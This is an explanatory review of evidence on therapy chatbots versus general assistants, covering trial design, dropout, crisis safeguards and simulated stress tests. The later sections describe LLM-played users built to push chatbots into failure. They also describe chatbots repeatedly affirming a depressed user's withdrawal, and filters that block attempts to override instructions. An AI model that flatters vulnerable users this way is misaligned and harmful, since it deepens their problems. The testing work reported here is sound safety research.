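To settle whether a therapy chatbot relieves symptoms better than a general assistant, a trial would need at least 392 people per group, or more than 620 if the same share skipped the final survey as in the ChatMind trial. It would also need to give both groups the same encouragement and equally appealing chatbots. Otherwise, a difference in symptoms could reflect disappointment with the assigned chatbot, however many people took part.

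### The models have changed

The general models in these trials are mostly old ones.

| Trial | General model | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sahab and colleagues | GPT-4 | Chats in January 2024 |
| Kuta and colleagues | GPT-4o, then GPT-4o-mini after a user's message limit | November 2024 to February 2025 |
| Rollwage and colleagues | GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Llama 3 | Published March 2026 |
| Elahimanesh and colleagues | GPT-4o | Published 2026 |
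| Zhu and colleagues | ChatGPT, with no version in the abstract | Submitted August 2026 |

None of these trials tested the models behind the leading assistants as of December 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4. The ChatMind results were more than a year old when they were published in April 2026, and today's ChatGPT is not the program that Kuta's participants used.

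Newer assistants have likely closed the gap that some of these trials found. Plain GPT-4 did badly in Afghanistan at least partly because it tended to avoid discussing depression, and a developer can change that in an update. But a model that is better at mathematics or programming doesn't necessarily relieve depression better, and none of these trials tested successive versions of an assistant. Companies can also move therapy chatbots that run on a general model to a newer one, so ChatMind may have improved along with ChatGPT.

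Limbic's layer improved four different models by similar amounts, which suggests that good specialized design might remain useful as models change. But all four models were on the market at around the same time. A later model might do much of the same work without the layer, which would shrink the layer's advantage.

Readers often can't tell how outdated a result is. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* cites a review in which 136 of 137 studies (99.3%) tested closed models without giving enough detail to identify the version. If another team repeated one of those studies and got a different result, nobody could tell whether the original finding was wrong or the model had changed.

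## How many participants drop out, and how does that change the results?

Roughly one in five people who get a therapy chatbot in a trial don't complete the final questionnaire. *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (Jabir, Lin and colleagues, 2024) pooled 41 randomized trials, mostly of rule-based programs. Chatbot groups lost 18% of their members in trials of up to eight weeks and 27% in longer ones. Dropout in individual trials ranged from 0% to 71%. The real average may be higher, because some small trials with heavy dropout seem to have gone unpublished.

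When comparing groups, it matters even more whether one loses more people than the other, which researchers call differential dropout. In the shorter trials, the odds of leaving were 1.52 times as high with a chatbot as on a waitlist. If 15% of the waitlist group left, about 21% of the chatbot group would. Against active controls, the ratio was 0.96, which is practically no difference. (The paper calls these figures log odds ratios but treats 1 as no difference, so they must be ordinary odds ratios.) People on a waitlist have a reason to stay because they get the chatbot at the end, whereas people given an e-book have nothing more to receive.

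### Dropout and use in the main trials

The dropout figures below for Woebot, XiaoE, MISHA and Minder come from participant counts in *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*. MISHA is a stress-coaching chatbot for students in Switzerland, and researchers tested Minder with students in Vancouver.

| Trial | Dropout | Use of the assigned program |
|---|---|---|
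| Woebot or e-book, 2 weeks | Woebot 9%, e-book 31% | — |
| Tess or e-book, 2 or 4 weeks | Tess 0%, e-book 4% | About 285 messages per Tess user, including Tess's own |
| XiaoE or e-book, 1 week | XiaoE 10%, e-book 35% | — |
| MISHA or control | MISHA 40%, control 20% | — |
| Minder or control | Minder 20%, control 17% | — |
| Generative or rule-based Woebot, 2 weeks | — | Generative 267 exchanges, rule-based 342 |
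| Therabot or waitlist | — | About 6 hours and 260 messages |
| Limbic Care or PDF workbook, 6 weeks | — | Limbic Care 61 minutes, workbook 16 minutes |
| Kai, group therapy or waitlist, 12 weeks | — | 61% still using Kai in week 12; 10 of 12 group sessions attended |
| ChatMind, ChatGPT or questionnaires, 3 weeks | 36%, 40% and 35%, or 66%, 47% and 44% (the paper gives both) | All nine sessions: ChatMind 39%, ChatGPT 62% |
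| Nancy or ChatGPT, 4 weeks | — | Nancy 17.2 turns per day of use, ChatGPT 16.4 |

*Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found data on log-ins, dropout or completed modules for only some of the trials it included.

Zhang and colleagues warn about two trials in which dropout differed between groups by more than 15 percentage points. They took that limit from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government program that rates education research. The difference was 24 points in the XiaoE trial and 34 points in a Hong Kong trial that compared a chatbot with a nurse hotline. All 62 people in the Hong Kong trial's chatbot group seem to have finished, compared with 41 of 62 in the hotline group. Zhang and colleagues still rated the XiaoE trial as having a low risk of bias from missing data.

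### How dropout can create a benefit and hide a harm

In a hypothetical trial, ten people in each group start with a PHQ-9 score of 12. By the end, each person has either improved to 8 or worsened to 16. Everyone on the waitlist answers the final questionnaire, but most chatbot users who feel worse have deleted the app and ignore the researchers' emails.

| | Waitlist | Useless chatbot | Harmful chatbot |
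|---|---|---|---|
| People who improve to 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| People who worsen to 16 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| True average at the end | 11.2 | 11.2 | 12.8 |
| Worsened people who drop out | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Average among those who answer | 11.2 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| Recorded as worse | 4 of 10 | 1 of 7 | 1 of 5 |

The useless chatbot appears to reduce depression by about two points. The harmful one made two extra people worse, and its true result is 1.6 points worse than the waitlist's, yet it appears to be 1.6 points better. Counting the people who deteriorated doesn't reveal the problem either, because both chatbots appear to protect their users from getting worse.

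Dropout can also bias a trial against a chatbot. If people who recover quickly lose interest and leave, those who remain will have worse results, on average, than everyone who started.

*Conversational Agents in the Treatment of Mental Health Problems* (Gaffney, Mansell and Tai, 2019) describes an older study that lost 1,846 of the 2,109 people assigned to the comparison group (88%) and 132 of the 559 assigned to the chatbot group (24%). The researchers then excluded another 236 chatbot users who had not completed at least 15 days of the program. The 191 who remained were presumably the ones who liked the program most.

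### Replacing the missing scores

An intention-to-treat analysis keeps dropouts in their assigned group, but researchers still have to decide how to handle the scores those people never gave.

Kuta and colleagues used a mixed model in the ChatMind trial, which estimates the average starting score and average change for each group while allowing each person to start above or below the average. The researchers can keep people who answered only the first questionnaire in the analysis, because their answers help to estimate the starting scores. But the estimate of change comes mostly from people who answered twice.

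In the Nancy trial, Zhu and colleagues used multiple imputation. A computer predicts each missing score from the recorded data and adds some random variation, then repeats the process to make several completed datasets. Researchers analyze each dataset and average the results. The variance of that average, which determines the width of the confidence interval, is:

T = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

Here m is the number of datasets, W is the average variance within a dataset, and B is the variance between the datasets' results. If the filled-in scores vary a lot from one dataset to the next, B is large and the interval widens. The wider interval accounts for uncertainty in the predictions, but it doesn't correct predictions that are all wrong in the same direction.

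In their usual form, both methods assume that scores are "missing at random". Despite the name, this means that dropout can depend on anything in the model, such as age or starting score, but that among people who are alike in those respects, it doesn't depend on the missing score. A model that includes age can allow for older people leaving more often, but it can't allow for people leaving because they felt terrible in week two if nobody measured how they felt that week.

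In the imaginary trial, everyone started with a score of 12, so the recorded data don't distinguish those who left from those who stayed. Multiple imputation would estimate the missing scores from the people who answered, and the false benefit would remain. Researchers can't fully test the assumption behind imputation without the missing scores. They can make it more plausible by sending short weekly questionnaires, which can record a rising score before the person leaves. Kuta's team measured symptoms only at the start and the end.

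### Two counts of who left the ChatMind trial

The paper on ChatMind gives one set of dropout figures in its table of participants and another in its text:

| | ChatMind | ChatGPT | Questionnaires only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 44 | 60 | 43 |
| Dropouts according to the table | 29 (66%) | 28 (47%) | 19 (44%) |
| No final survey according to the text | 16 (36%) | 24 (40%) | 15 (35%) |

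Kuta and colleagues tested whether dropout differed between the groups and found "a strong trend" (χ² = 5.14, P = .08). That result matches the figures in the table, but the figures in the text give a χ² of about 0.3 and a P value of about .86, which is no sign of a difference. The researchers therefore seem to have used the table's figures when they wrote that ChatMind had lost substantially more people. They gave this loss as their reason for making intention-to-treat the main analysis.

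The table's dropout count may also include people who answered the final survey but hadn't followed the instructions. This is consistent with the numbers, since 15 ChatMind users did not drop out according to the table and 17 completed every session. But the paper labels everyone in the count as a dropout.

If the text is right, the groups lost similar shares of people and 28 ChatMind users gave a final score. If the table is right, only 15 did, and ChatMind lost far more of its users than ChatGPT. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the people who left the ChatMind group were doing worse than the model assumed, while those who left the questionnaire group were doing as expected. ChatMind's 2.67-point advantage on the PHQ-9 would then shrink by the size of the error multiplied by the share of missing scores. The low end of its confidence interval is 0.6 points, so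 the advantage would stop being significant at:

Text: 0.6 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 1.7 points worse than assumed

Table: 0.6 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.9 points worse than assumed

Neither error would be large on a 27-point scale. ChatMind's 0.19-point lead over ChatGPT is even more fragile. If the people who dropped out of either chatbot group were three points worse than assumed, ChatGPT would lead by about 0.4 points using the table's figures, but ChatMind would lead by about 0.3 using the text's.

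The paper also reports that each additional year of age reduced the odds of completing the final survey by about 5%, so a 60-year-old's odds were little more than a third of a 40-year-old's. People who felt positive about AI were more likely to stay. Those whose depression was more severe and disruptive at the start tended to leave (P = .05), which is worrying in a trial that found no harm, although the statistical model accounts for their starting scores.

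Both sets of figures may also understate dropout. If the researchers assigned all 185 volunteers before the first questionnaire, as the abstract states, then only about half of them (92) gave a final score, even by the text's more favorable figures.

### Do some designs keep more people?

In the 11 trials in *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, chatbot groups were not significantly more likely than comparison groups to finish the program (odds ratio 1.22, confidence interval 0.57 to 2.62). The review calls this outcome adherence, but it reflects only how many people finished, not how much they used the program.

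Two reviewers rated each chatbot from 1 to 5 on six features, based on published descriptions. Chatbots rated high for emotional responsiveness kept more of their participants than their comparison groups did (odds ratio 3.03), as did those rated high for frequent interaction (4.18) and for timely, tailored feedback (4.62). Chatbots rated low on these features had no significant advantage.

The apparent link between better feedback and lower dropout comes largely from the trials of Woebot and XiaoE. Both compared a chatbot with an e-book that about a third of readers abandoned, and their participant counts give odds ratios of about 4.5 and 4.7. Those ratios could reflect how easily people give up on e-books rather than any effect of feedback. Testing the effect of feedback would require two versions of one chatbot, with and without it.

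Human support may reduce dropout more than reminders do. In the longer trials that Jabir and colleagues pooled, about a fifth of participants dropped out of programs with human support, compared with about a third for programs without it. Reminders had no clear benefit. In short trials, dropout was higher with reminders (24%) than without them (11%), but the difference could be due to chance, and researchers may send more reminders when they expect people to leave.

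Olisaeloka and colleagues looked at user experience in the same 21 studies they had reviewed for safety. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) reports that users were fairly satisfied but that use commonly declined over time, which it links to limited interactivity and to a loss of trust after inaccurate or ill-fitting replies. The loss of trust is more troubling for research on harm, because it suggests that the people who received the worst replies may be among the first to stop using the chatbot. If they also skip the final survey, the results won't include their experience.

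### Use outside trials

In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, Shoshani and colleagues report that 100% of Kai's users were active in the first week, 83% in week four, 72% in week eight and 61% in week twelve. That is good retention for a mental health app, but these students had joined a study with a support team on call.

Outside trials, digital programs without human guidance can lose 96% of their users, according to *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*. That figure isn't directly comparable with the dropout rate of about one in five in chatbot trials, because people who stop using a chatbot can still answer the final questionnaire. It is also an extreme figure for digital programs in general. Chatbots may lose fewer participants than other apps, at least in trials. *Evaluating Conversational Agents for Mental Health* found an average dropout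 of 19% in chatbot studies and cites a figure of 35.5% for short trials of smartphone programs.

Trial participants get encouragement that ordinary users don't. The ChatMind trial sent reminders twice a week, and Therabot's app prompted people daily. If a benefit depends on continued use, it will probably be smaller for the public than for trial participants. But someone who uses an app on one bad night and never returns may have got what they needed.

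Studies of ordinary users also leave people out. *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (McAlister, Jewell and Huberty, 2026) analyzed 5,082 people who had paid for an app called Mental and used its chatbot, so it excludes anyone who gave up before paying. *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2026) followed people who had found the chatbot Clare on their own. They were highly distressed at the start, unlike the ChatMind volunteers, who weren't seeking treatment. Highly distressed people might use a chatbot more, and a bad reply can also do them more harm.

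### Do general assistants keep people longer?

The best evidence that general assistants retain more participants than therapy chatbots is the ChatMind trial, in which 62% of ChatGPT users completed the program, compared with 39% of ChatMind users. The gap is too large to attribute to chance, but the ChatGPT figure is self-reported, and ChatMind required more effort because users had to enter a promotional code and some sessions were longer. According to the figures in the paper's text, ChatGPT users were no more likely than ChatMind users to answer the final survey.

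The Nancy trial doesn't settle the question because its message figures cover only the days when people used their chatbot and don't show how many days that was.

Outside trials, general assistants have an advantage over therapy apps because people keep them for other reasons. Someone who deletes a therapy app has to find it again on the next bad day, but they still have ChatGPT on their phone because they use it for work. Having an assistant doesn't mean using it much, though. In *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited*, Torous cites data from more than 6,000 young Americans whose median use of generative AI apps was under a minute a day. The median doesn't measure use among the heaviest users, who are most likely to be at risk of dependence.

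### Is longer use a good sign?

The Kai and Rosie trials couldn't show whether heavier use makes people better or worse, and Torous asks what researchers should count as a dose. Their conclusions can depend on whether they measure minutes, sessions or completed exercises. A person might spend an hour going over the same worry, or ten minutes planning a difficult phone call and then make the call.

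*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey, found that people who use chatbots more often for support also tend to feel a stronger working relationship with them. The correlation was modest (0.26). Feeling understood might bring people back, or repeated conversations might build the bond. Clinicians usually welcome a strong bond with a therapist, but therapy is supposed to end. If someone still talks to a chatbot every night after a year, usage data alone can't show whether it is helping or has become a substitute for other people.

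To find out, researchers would have to assign different amounts of use at random. The Tess trial came close, but its two chatbot groups differed in both program length and prompt frequency, and neither was large enough to show whether more use caused harm.

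## What safety protocols do the two kinds of system have?

A crisis protocol has to pick out possible signs of suicidal thinking from thousands of ordinary complaints and then steer the person towards help. These signs can be ambiguous. Someone who types "Everyone would be better off without me" might be thinking about suicide or sulking after an argument. Therapy chatbots and general assistants now share many of the methods for detecting and responding to such messages.

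### One message through generative Woebot

In Woebot Health's 2023 trial, a message to the generative version had to pass several checks before the user got a generated reply:

1. The program that screened for signs of danger, a crisis classifier, kept flagged messages from the language model and offered the user helplines instead.
2. A second classifier checked whether the message was on topic. Gibberish, unrelated questions and attempts to override the program's instructions led back to the exercise.
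3. The software searched a library of vetted material for an answer. According to Olisaeloka and colleagues, the language model filled gaps only where the library fell short.
4. Each request to the model came with rules, such as not to diagnose, give medical advice or repeat a user's offensive language.
5. A filter from Microsoft, which hosted the model, looked for hateful, sexually violent and self-harm language in both the message and the draft reply. Woebot's own software then checked the draft's format and searched it for banned words.

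Only the first check led to a helpline. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* reports that the people who labeled training examples for this check's classifier looked for "clear intent to harm themselves or others" or a mention of recent action. "Everyone would be better off without me" states no intent, so the classifier could easily miss it. The topic check would probably let it through too, because users are supposed to share negative thoughts in Woebot's exercise for low moods. The conversation could then continue with cognitive distortions, as it could in the scripted version. Microsoft's filter could also have caught the message, but it was meant to block harmful text, not to find people who needed help.

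Before the trial, testers posed as 42 invented users, each with a short history and three negative thoughts, and saw no rule violations. But the paper reports no error rate for the crisis classifier, so readers can't tell how many hints of a crisis it missed.

### A prompt on its own

HopeBot, a depression-screening chatbot based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, relied on its prompt for safety instead of separate checks. When testers sent it simulated suicidal messages, it replied with generic reassurance and didn't direct them to emergency care. This failure is especially worrying because HopeBot administers the PHQ-9, which asks about suicidal thoughts.

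When a system relies on a prompt alone, the same model has to follow the script, keep the conversation going and detect signs of danger. If it misses a sign, no other program can catch the mistake.

Developers can add a safety check without altering the model. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe an assistant, tested by Vossen and colleagues, that used ordinary ChatGPT for supportive conversation while separate software monitored the conversation for high-risk topics. When the software detected one, it bypassed ChatGPT and sent a prewritten message with crisis lines, so the chatbot switched from generative to rule-based responses in a crisis.

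### Safeguards in 21 studies

Many of the chatbots in the 21 studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed had more than one safeguard. The studies came from 11 countries, and the search for them ended in July 2025.

| Safeguard | Studies (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on selected text | 12 |
| Instructions in a prompt | 9 |
| Retrieval from a curated library | 4 |
| Filters, risk classifiers or scripted rules around the model | 5 |
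| Some human oversight during use | 7 |
| Exclusion of people with suicidal thoughts | 5 |
| Formal monitoring of adverse events | 2 |

(The figures for retrieval, filters and human oversight count the systems that the review cites as examples.)

Developers fine-tune chatbots with very different amounts of care. One Chinese team used 56,000 questions and answers that psychologists had checked, along with text from the web. TeaBot's developers used 240 examples of distorted thinking. Wellness Buddy, for students in Kenya, was trained on synthetic conversations and on public datasets that nobody had adapted to Kenya. Even good training text only makes a suitable reply more likely, so fine-tuning is at best a weak safeguard against rare emergencies.

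Retrieval gives developers more control over what a chatbot says. Ana, a chatbot for caregivers, searched a library assembled by experts for a matching passage, which GPT-3.5 then rephrased. TeaBot could decline to answer when its classifier's confidence in the match was too low. These methods reduce invented facts, but they help a suicidal user only if the library contains something suitable and the software detects that the user needs it.

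Crisis protocols varied just as much. Clare R was designed to flag more messages than necessary and pass them to human reviewers. When it detected a safety concern, it directed the user to crisis services and blocked further use of the app. Emohaa, a Chinese chatbot, used a suicide-risk classifier to trigger a defined response. Three studies described no detailed protocol and only told users to seek help elsewhere in an emergency.

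Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that systems with several layers "appeared to consistently outperform" simpler ones. This is plausible because a second check can catch what the first one misses, but the studies did not compare the same chatbot with and without its extra layers. Only two of the studies formally monitored adverse events. Testers found HopeBot's failure because they looked for it, and a team that never sent its chatbot a suicidal message would have had no such failure to report.

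The review may also make the field look more careful than it is, because it included only studies that gave some information about safety. *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had no such requirement. Of its 20 studies, three briefly mentioned potential harms, and none systematically tested its model's safety with high-risk users. Eighteen used fine-tuning or similar training, which Cho's team treated as a way of building a chatbot, not as protection against harm.

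### Clinicians who read every reply

Clinicians supervised every Therabot reply, which was the strictest human review in the 21 studies. They made 13 corrections, all after participants had received the bad replies, so this kind of review could limit harm but not always prevent it.

Having clinicians read every message also takes a lot of time. If a clinician needed 30 seconds to read each of the 26,000 messages that participants sent, along with Therabot's answer, the review would take about 217 hours over the eight weeks, or 27 hours a week for roughly 100 users. At the same rate of use, an app with 100,000 users would need nearly 700 full-time reviewers, some of them working at night.

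Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest that software should flag risky conversations for people to read. Clare and Emohaa already had human moderators who reviewed flagged content. Clinicians supervised the use of Limbic Care alongside group therapy, so any patient who worried them already had a therapist.

### Keeping people at risk out

Five of the 21 studies excluded people with suicidal thoughts, and one of those also excluded anyone in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. Another team used the PHQ-9 to screen out people with severe depression. Researchers exclude these people for ethical reasons, but doing so also improves the chatbot's safety record, because it gives the chatbot fewer chances to mishandle a suicidal crisis.

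People who download an app usually don't go through this screening. A company could ask about suicide at sign-up, but anyone its app turned away could open ChatGPT instead. The app would record less harm, but the person might be no safer. Clare R blocks users in a crisis, which has the same drawback unless they follow its advice to contact a crisis service.

General assistants screen users mainly by age, and the screening is not very strict. Users of Claude's website must state that they are 18 or over, and Anthropic closes accounts that it confirms belong to minors. An adult with psychosis or a recent suicide attempt can sign up like anyone else.

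### How often do crisis classifiers fail?

Suicidal messages are rare, so a classifier that finds most of them will usually flag many harmless ones too. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. That is 500 in a million. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

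Correct flags = 500 × 0.90 = 450

False alarms = 999,500 × 0.01 ≈ 9,995

Share of flags that are correct = 450 ÷ 10,445 ≈ 4%

A human reviewer would have to read about 23 flagged messages to find one real case. Developers can set the classifier to flag fewer messages, but then it will miss more hints. OpenAI describes the same trade-off and accepts some false alarms to catch more of the dangerous conversations.

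A therapy chatbot may have an easier task here because a larger share of its users' messages are about distress. If 1% of messages were suicidal, nearly half of the same classifier's flags would be correct, and reviewers could spend far more of their time on people who need them.

The best published figures for a therapy chatbot come from Ash, an app made by Slingshot AI. Its developers further trained a general model on more than 900,000 hours of mental health transcripts and added 18 safeguards. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed, for up to a year and without a control group, 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety. The latest version includes data up to September 2026.

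Ash's classifiers flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions, or about 1%. Clinicians read all 76 and confirmed that the model had given the user information about crisis lines, emergency services or other human support. The researchers also checked 1,200 randomly chosen sessions for crisis messages that the classifiers had missed, and found none.

This is encouraging, but the classifiers may still have missed some crises. If they had missed 17 sessions in the whole study, a random check of this size would still have found none of them about one time in 20. The classifiers would then have caught 76 of 93 crises, or 82%, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from 82% to 100%.

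Hull and colleagues also cite an audit of 20,000 real conversations that found no suicide-related conversation without a referral to help. Three mentions of self-harm without suicidal intent did not trigger the crisis response. Clinicians read only the conversations that software had flagged, so they could have missed hints that the software did not detect.

The people in the Ash study were at lower risk than many ordinary users. The study excluded anyone with psychosis, severe addiction or active suicidal thoughts that called for urgent help. It also required at least one follow-up questionnaire, which removed people who tried Ash and never reported back. Of the 299 participants, 82 had no PHQ-9 score at six weeks, and five of the 217 who did had deteriorated. The paper's five authors also have financial ties to the company behind Ash: three are current or former employees, one holds advisor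 shares, and one received a research grant from the company.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do now

General assistants began with simpler protections than Ash's. THE Journal (2025) reported in September that ChatGPT referred suicidal users to hotlines, such as 988 in the United States and Samaritans in Britain. The article mentioned human review only for cases of possible harm to others.

The following month, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal answers and rated replies. It also began moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and suggesting breaks during long sessions. Anthropic had meanwhile introduced a classifier that scans conversations on Claude's website for signs of suicide or self-harm. When it detects such signs, a banner offers a helpline or a chat with a trained person, through a network of services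 in more than 170 countries.

Both companies have published scores on their own tests:

| Share of suitable replies | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| ChatGPT, psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| ChatGPT, emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |
| Claude, long conversations about suicide and self-harm | 56% | 86% |
| Claude, taking over a troubled conversation from an older model | 36% | 91% |

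The ChatGPT rows compare the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5. The Claude rows compare Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, both without the standing instructions that the model gets on Claude's website.

The companies choose difficult test cases on purpose, so a score of 91% doesn't mean that one suicidal user in 11 gets a bad reply. OpenAI describes its test conversations as close to a "worst case", typically very long and seeded with bad replies from earlier models. It estimates that unsuitable replies about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% in live use, but it doesn't publish the starting rate, so the number of people who still get such replies is unknown.

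The size of the gains also depends on who grades the replies. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, then used them both to train the model and to score it, so a large improvement on those scores is unsurprising. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm. Their comparison is better evidence, although pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. Most of the ChatGPT conversations in the ChatMind trial used the older GPT-4o, so the trial's results probably overstate how risky later versions are in a crisis.

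Improvement hasn't been steady. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its new models had become worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that it had largely dealt with this by changing the instructions it gives them on its website. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, shows that Claude Fable 5.1 behaved suitably throughout 60% of long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm without those instructions, and 94% with them. The margins of error are 14 and 7 points, so the gap is too wide to be chance.

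HopeBot's failure doesn't show that prompts are useless, because its prompt mostly covered the order and scoring of a questionnaire. Anthropic's prompt addresses particular mistakes, such as agreeing that self-harm works as a way of coping. Claude is also a far more capable model than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The same result is also a concern for people who use therapy apps. A company that builds an app on Claude accesses the model directly and has to supply its own instructions, classifier and helpline banner. Anthropic encourages developers to add safeguards comparable to its own. If a developer doesn't, a chatbot sold as therapy could handle a suicidal user worse than the general assistant that runs on the same model.

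In May 2026, OpenAI added two safeguards that work outside the chatbot's replies. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one of these, an optional alert to a friend or relative. The user names an adult, who has to accept the role. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person and suggests how to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to send the alert, and aims to do so within an hour. The contact learns that self-harm came up but doesn't see the user's chat with ChatGPT.

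The feature is optional, so it covers only people who set it up before a crisis and have someone to name, which may leave out the loneliest users. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can get similar alerts. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. THE Journal reported 700 million weekly users, so reviewing every case would mean reviewing the conversations of more than a million people a week.

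The other addition deals with warning signs spread over several days. Someone might write on Monday that they can't go on, then on Thursday ask about the dangers of a common painkiller, which looks harmless on its own. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern. Safe replies improved by 39% in tests of suicide and self-harm cases spanning several conversations. Related training improved them by 50% in long single conversations. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

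Google has published less. Jones Bell and Richardson (2026), in *An update on our mental health work*, describe a panel in Gemini that lets a user in crisis call, text or chat with a hotline with one touch. The option stays visible for the rest of the conversation. They also say Google has trained Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs, but they give no figures on how well these measures work.

### The differences that remain

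The presence of safeguards no longer distinguishes therapy chatbots from general AI assistants. ChatGPT and Claude both use crisis classifiers, refer users to helplines and were trained with expert advice, and human reviewers check some ChatGPT cases. Many of the therapy chatbots that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed had fewer safeguards.

Systems respond differently after flagging a message as a possible crisis. Woebot withheld the message from its language model, which ruled out a harmful generated reply but left someone who had just mentioned suicide with only a list of helplines. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offer a helpline and can continue the conversation. This might keep a frightened person company until they call someone, but it also gives the model more chances to write something harmful. Ash, also a therapy chatbot, differs from Woebot in that its language model gives out the crisis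 information itself.

The two kinds of system differ more clearly in the range of topics they permit. Woebot could send users back to the exercise whenever they strayed, with little downside for anyone. A general assistant has to help nurses, novelists and suicidal users who ask about overdoses, and it often has only their own explanation of why they are asking. Common Sense Media, which tested Claude with teenagers in mind, credits it with offering crisis resources but concludes that a general assistant can't reliably balance informing, listening and referring people to help.

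A therapy chatbot can also be part of a clinical service that provides treatment, as Limbic Care was. By contrast, ChatGPT's alerts go to a friend, who can visit but usually can't provide treatment. A therapy app that someone downloads on their own lacks the support of a clinical service.

The published error rates can't show which kind of system is safer because they come from different tests. Hull and colleagues looked for missed crises in ordinary sessions with people they had screened, while Anthropic graded whole conversations that its staff had designed to be difficult. Ash would probably score below 100% on Anthropic's test, and Claude would probably score well above 94% on a random sample of everyday chats.

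## Which kind handles simulated crises better?

Neither kind is consistently better. In tests run by its maker, the therapy chatbot Ash gave fewer harmful replies than most general models, but a version of Claude did about as well. Common Sense Media rated Wysa, a therapy app, "unacceptable" for teenagers, the same rating it had given ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes both general and specialist models as inconsistent in responding to simulated prompts about suicide.

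### How a simulated test works

Researchers can't send suicidal people to a chatbot to see whether it makes a mistake, so they simulate users instead. The simplest tests use a fixed list of messages and grade one reply to each. In newer tests, an LLM plays the user, so the conversation can change in response to the chatbot's replies.

VERA-MH, a free test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, works in the newer way. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe three steps:

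1. An LLM plays 100 invented people and has two conversations as each of them, with up to 30 turns. Thirty of the people are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at none. They also differ in age, isolation, recent troubles and how openly they mention suicidal thoughts.
2. A second LLM reads each conversation and answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no. They cover whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the person to human help, was supportive and made the limits of AI clear.
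3. Software turns the answers into ratings, which range from "best practice" to "high potential for harm", and combines them across conversations.

Suppose a simulated user writes, "Everyone would be better off without me." A chatbot that offers only sympathy would lose marks for missing the risk. One that immediately gives a helpline number could still lose marks if it doesn't ask whether the user is thinking about suicide.

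The LLM has to simulate users realistically. In early versions of VERA-MH, the simulated users wrote several flawless paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely, which few people in despair would do. The developers gave the LLM new instructions, including one to end the conversation if the chatbot had nothing more to offer.

The graders also need to agree. Clinicians trained to use the VERA-MH questions agreed with each other at 0.77, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. LLM graders agreed with clinicians at least as well. This is good agreement, but it doesn't show that the standard the graders share is right.

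Belli and colleagues used VERA-MH to test Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4. All four are general models, so the results can't show how a therapy chatbot compares.

### Nine general models under pressure

SIM-VAIL covers more conditions than VERA-MH and puts more pressure on the chatbot. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues used it to test nine general models in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026). Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment. Each also wanted one of six things, such as agreement with a distorted belief, approval for a risky plan or an exclusive friendship with the chatbot. The 30 resulting profiles each talked to every model three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up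 to ten turns.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user, with instructions to stay in character while trying to get the chatbot to make a mistake. Another Claude model graded each conversation for concerning behavior, from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful).

One profile is a depressed person who has been canceling plans and skipping therapy and keeps asking whether it's all right to take a break from everything. Telling them once that they deserve rest is kind, but a chatbot that agrees ten times has encouraged them to avoid everyone who might help. Weilnhammer and colleagues call this a "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop", in which replies that each seem supportive gradually make the problem worse.

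On average, scores got worse as conversations went on, most steeply when the user showed signs of mania or psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, some got worse gradually, some went wrong almost immediately and stayed that way, and some went wrong and then recovered. The simulated user kept trying to cause a failure, which may partly explain why scores got worse.

When the researchers replaced the chatbot's first clearly concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue, its next five replies scored slightly better, by about 0.4 points.

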